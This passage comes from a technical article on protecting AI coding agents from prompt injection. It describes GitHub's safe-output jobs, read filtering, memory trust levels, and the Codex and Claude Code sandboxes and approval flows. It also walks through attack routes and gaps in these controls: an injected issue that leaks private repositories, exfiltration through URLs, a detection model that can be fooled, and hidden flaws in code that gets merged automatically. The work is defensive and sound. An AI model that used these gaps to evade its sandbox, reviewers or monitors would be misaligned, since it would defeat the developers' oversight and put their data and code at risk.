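| Threat detection | No write access | The agent's proposed changes and the original task |
| Write | Permission to make the types of change the developer has allowed | The proposed changes, if the detection job passes them |

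The agent doesn't have to give up write access at the right moment because it never has any. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft from October, states this as a formal requirement. If *P*(*t*) is the set of permissions the agent has at time *t*, and *W* is the set of write permissions, then

*P*(*t*) ∩ *W* = ∅

from the agent's start to its end. This is a rule for implementers, which GitHub checks with tests and code review, and not a proof like Dongol's.

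One component, the firewall's setup process, drops its permissions as a daemon would. It needs the power to change network rules, and it gives up that power before launching the agent. The same job installs languages such as Python earlier, so the firewall's limits on the agent apparently don't cover that step. A malicious download during installation would still not have access to the write job's credentials, because those exist only in the later job.

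### What the write job checks

The agent proposes a change by calling a tool, for instance one named for creating an issue. The request then goes through several steps:

1. A gateway in its own container checks that the request has the right format and adds it to a file. Nothing changes on GitHub yet.
2. When the agent finishes, the harness replaces any known secrets in its output files and uploads them to GitHub's storage.
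3. The detection job examines the files.
4. The write job downloads them, runs its own checks and makes the changes that pass.

The October specification sets the order of the checks, which cover the request's format, the number of requests of each type, unsafe text, web addresses, the target repository and any references to other items. A request that fails any check never reaches GitHub's interface for making changes.

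These checks limit what an injection can do. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, an agent can create only one issue, one comment or one pull request per run unless the developer raises the limit. (A pull request is a proposed code change that someone normally reviews before it is merged.) Comments go to the issue or pull request that started the workflow unless the developer lets the agent choose another target. If the developer has set a list of approved domains, the write job removes addresses on other domains from links and images. In EchoLeak, data left Microsoft 365 Copilot through such addresses.

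The agent's code edits reach the write job as a patch, a file that lists the changes. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, the write job applies the patch to a new branch and opens a pull request. The pull request starts as a draft, and the agent can't change that. By default, the patch can change at most 100 files and be no larger than one megabyte.

The write job also rejects patches to certain files unless the developer has set a different policy. These include lists of required packages, instruction files for agents, and anything in a top-level folder whose name starts with a dot, where many tools keep their settings. The project's README is also protected, because agents often load it as context. An injection therefore can't make a default workflow rewrite another agent's instructions or change settings in the way that worked against Copilot in VS Code.

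Unlike the limits on permissions and numbers of requests, the detection job depends on a model's judgment. A second model checks the proposed changes for leaked secrets, malicious code or signs of an injection. GitHub's *Threat Detection* says that the job normally uses the same AI engine as the main agent, and that nothing gets written if the scan finds a threat or fails to finish. But the agent's output may contain text that fools the second model too, and developers can switch the scan off.

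GitHub says the scheme adds one job to each run. Pull requests from these agents also don't start the project's automated tests by default, so a developer has to configure or start them separately.

### Limiting what the agent reads

Taking away write access doesn't protect the data an agent can read. An agent that can read private repositories and post a public comment has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two once it reads a stranger's issue. The security company Noma found such a weakness in 2026. Levi's *GitLost* reports that a crafted issue in a public repository led an agent to reveal data from the same organisation's private repositories. GitHub's October specification lists private data reaching public places as a threat, and restricts by default what private workflows can publish. A workflow's author can turn this protection off unless the compiler is in strict mode.

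GitHub also limits what the agent can read in public repositories, by default showing it only content from owners, members and collaborators. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* presents this as the counterpart of limiting what an agent can export. The filter depends on who wrote the content and who has reviewed it, so rewording an injection doesn't help an outsider get past it. However, an agent meant to sort outsiders' bug reports can't see them until a maintainer approves each one or the developer lowers the threshold. A collaborator may also copy an outsider's text into a trusted comment. Conflux has the same problem with incomplete records of authorship.

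The same trust levels apply to memory that persists between runs. GitHub's specification has four levels, each with its own branch of the stored data. A run can read what more trusted runs saved, but not what less trusted runs saved. This keeps the planted memories described in the previous section from reaching more trusted runs without making the agent forget everything, provided the system assigns each run the right level.

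### Sandboxes on the developer's own computer

Codex and Claude Code can also run on a developer's computer, where a hijacked agent could reach personal files and saved passwords. On macOS, both use Seatbelt, Apple's sandboxing framework. On Linux, both use bubblewrap, a program that starts a command with a restricted view of the system, and Codex adds a seccomp filter.

| | Codex | Claude Code's command sandbox |
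|---|---|---|
| Where commands may write | The project folder and temporary folders, except for some settings | The current folder and the session's temporary folder |
| Network | Off by default | Through a proxy that controls access |
| Native Windows | Has its own sandbox | Not supported |
| How a command can get more access | Approval from the user or a reviewing model | It may retry outside the sandbox |

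Codex keeps its own settings folder and Git's internal folder read-only even inside a project that the agent may edit. OpenAI's *Permissions* explains that users can add rules to a permission profile to stop commands from reading particular files, such as those holding passwords. Arrange Act Assert, a software developer's site, points out that Claude Code's sandbox also can't identify secret files unless the user configures it.

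Anthropic, the company that makes Claude Code, says the agent's sandbox restricts shell commands but not the other built-in tools, outside tool servers or hooks (commands that run automatically at certain points). Li and colleagues found the reverse gap, where the shell was the unchecked route. A user can put everything behind one boundary by running all of Claude Code inside a container or Anthropic's sandbox runtime. Codex handles its outside tools separately and asks for approval when a tool is labelled as having side effects, so this protection depends on the tool's developer having labelled it correctly.

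Neither sandbox tightens when the agent first reads something untrusted. The sequence for a typical local session looks like this:

| Stage | Codex with its usual settings | Claude Code with the command sandbox on |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Can edit the project, with no network access for commands | Commands can write to the current folder, with network access through the proxy |
| First untrusted read | Often a file in the project or a web search result | Often a file in the project or a web page |
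| Afterwards | The same permissions, and more if someone approves | The same permissions, and more if a command runs outside the sandbox |

Codex can read untrusted web content even with the network off, because its search tool is separate. By default, the tool returns pages from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching them live. Since Codex doesn't contact the site, the request can't carry data to the site's owner, which removes one of the risks of reading tools. OpenAI requires its own staff to use the cached version, but it still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

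### Prompts that lift a restriction

In its usual local mode, Codex asks the user before it runs a command that needs the network or edits a file outside the project. Once someone approves, the harness can start the next command with more access, so the kernel's restrictions aren't permanent for the agent, even if they are for a command that is already running.

The agent asks for more access after it has read the project, whereas a fence would remove access beforehand. By then an injection may already be influencing the agent, and the attacker may have caused the request the user sees. The high approval rate cited earlier suggests that many users don't examine each request closely.

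Codex can send these requests to a reviewing model instead. Actions that stay inside the sandbox aren't reviewed. The reviewer checks for signs of data theft, attempts to find passwords, lasting damage to security and destructive actions. It refuses anything it rates as a critical risk, and allows high-risk actions only if the user has authorised them clearly enough. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't go ahead. This spares users from reading every prompt, but the restriction again depends on a model's judgment.

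A user can also make the restriction last by setting Codex's approval setting to "never", which prevents the agent from asking to leave the sandbox. If the agent also has read-only access, it can only read files, and OpenAI suggests this combination for automated jobs. The same setting is dangerous with the sandbox off, because the agent can then act without restrictions or the user's approval. Administrators can prevent this by limiting which permission profiles or sandbox modes employees may choose. OpenAI requires its own staff to run Codex inside the sandbox, and connections to unfamiliar domains need approval.

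Containers sometimes block the kernel features that Codex's own sandbox needs to work. In that case, OpenAI advises relying on the container for isolation and running Codex with its sandbox off. It warns that a malicious project can then steal anything inside the container, including the user's Codex credentials, and recommends this setup only for trusted repositories.

### Bad code in a proposed change

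The agent's job in all these products is to write code, so an injection can make it write bad code. Even offline, it can add a hidden flaw to a login check. As with the OpenSMTPD bug, the damage comes later, when a person or another program runs the code with more permissions than the agent had.

GitHub accepts this risk in its specification, which states that a hijacked agent may still produce plausible but inappropriate content within its limits, and that the agent still controls what the write job pushes. Checking the size of a patch and the files it touches does little to show whether the code is safe. The detection job may catch an obvious backdoor but miss a subtle flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake.

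Both companies therefore rely on review. OpenAI tells users to always check Codex's output and the log of its actions. When GitHub released an early preview of Agentic Workflows, a person had to approve every pull request before it could be merged, according to Itdaily's *GitHub launches Agentic Workflows for automated repository management*. The current documentation lists an experimental option that lets the write job merge a pull request once the request passes the project's policy checks. Another option lets the write job start a new session of GitHub's coding agent, whose permissions may differ from the first agent's. If a developer turns on automatic merging without requiring human approval, a stranger's issue could lead to a code change that only automated checks have reviewed.
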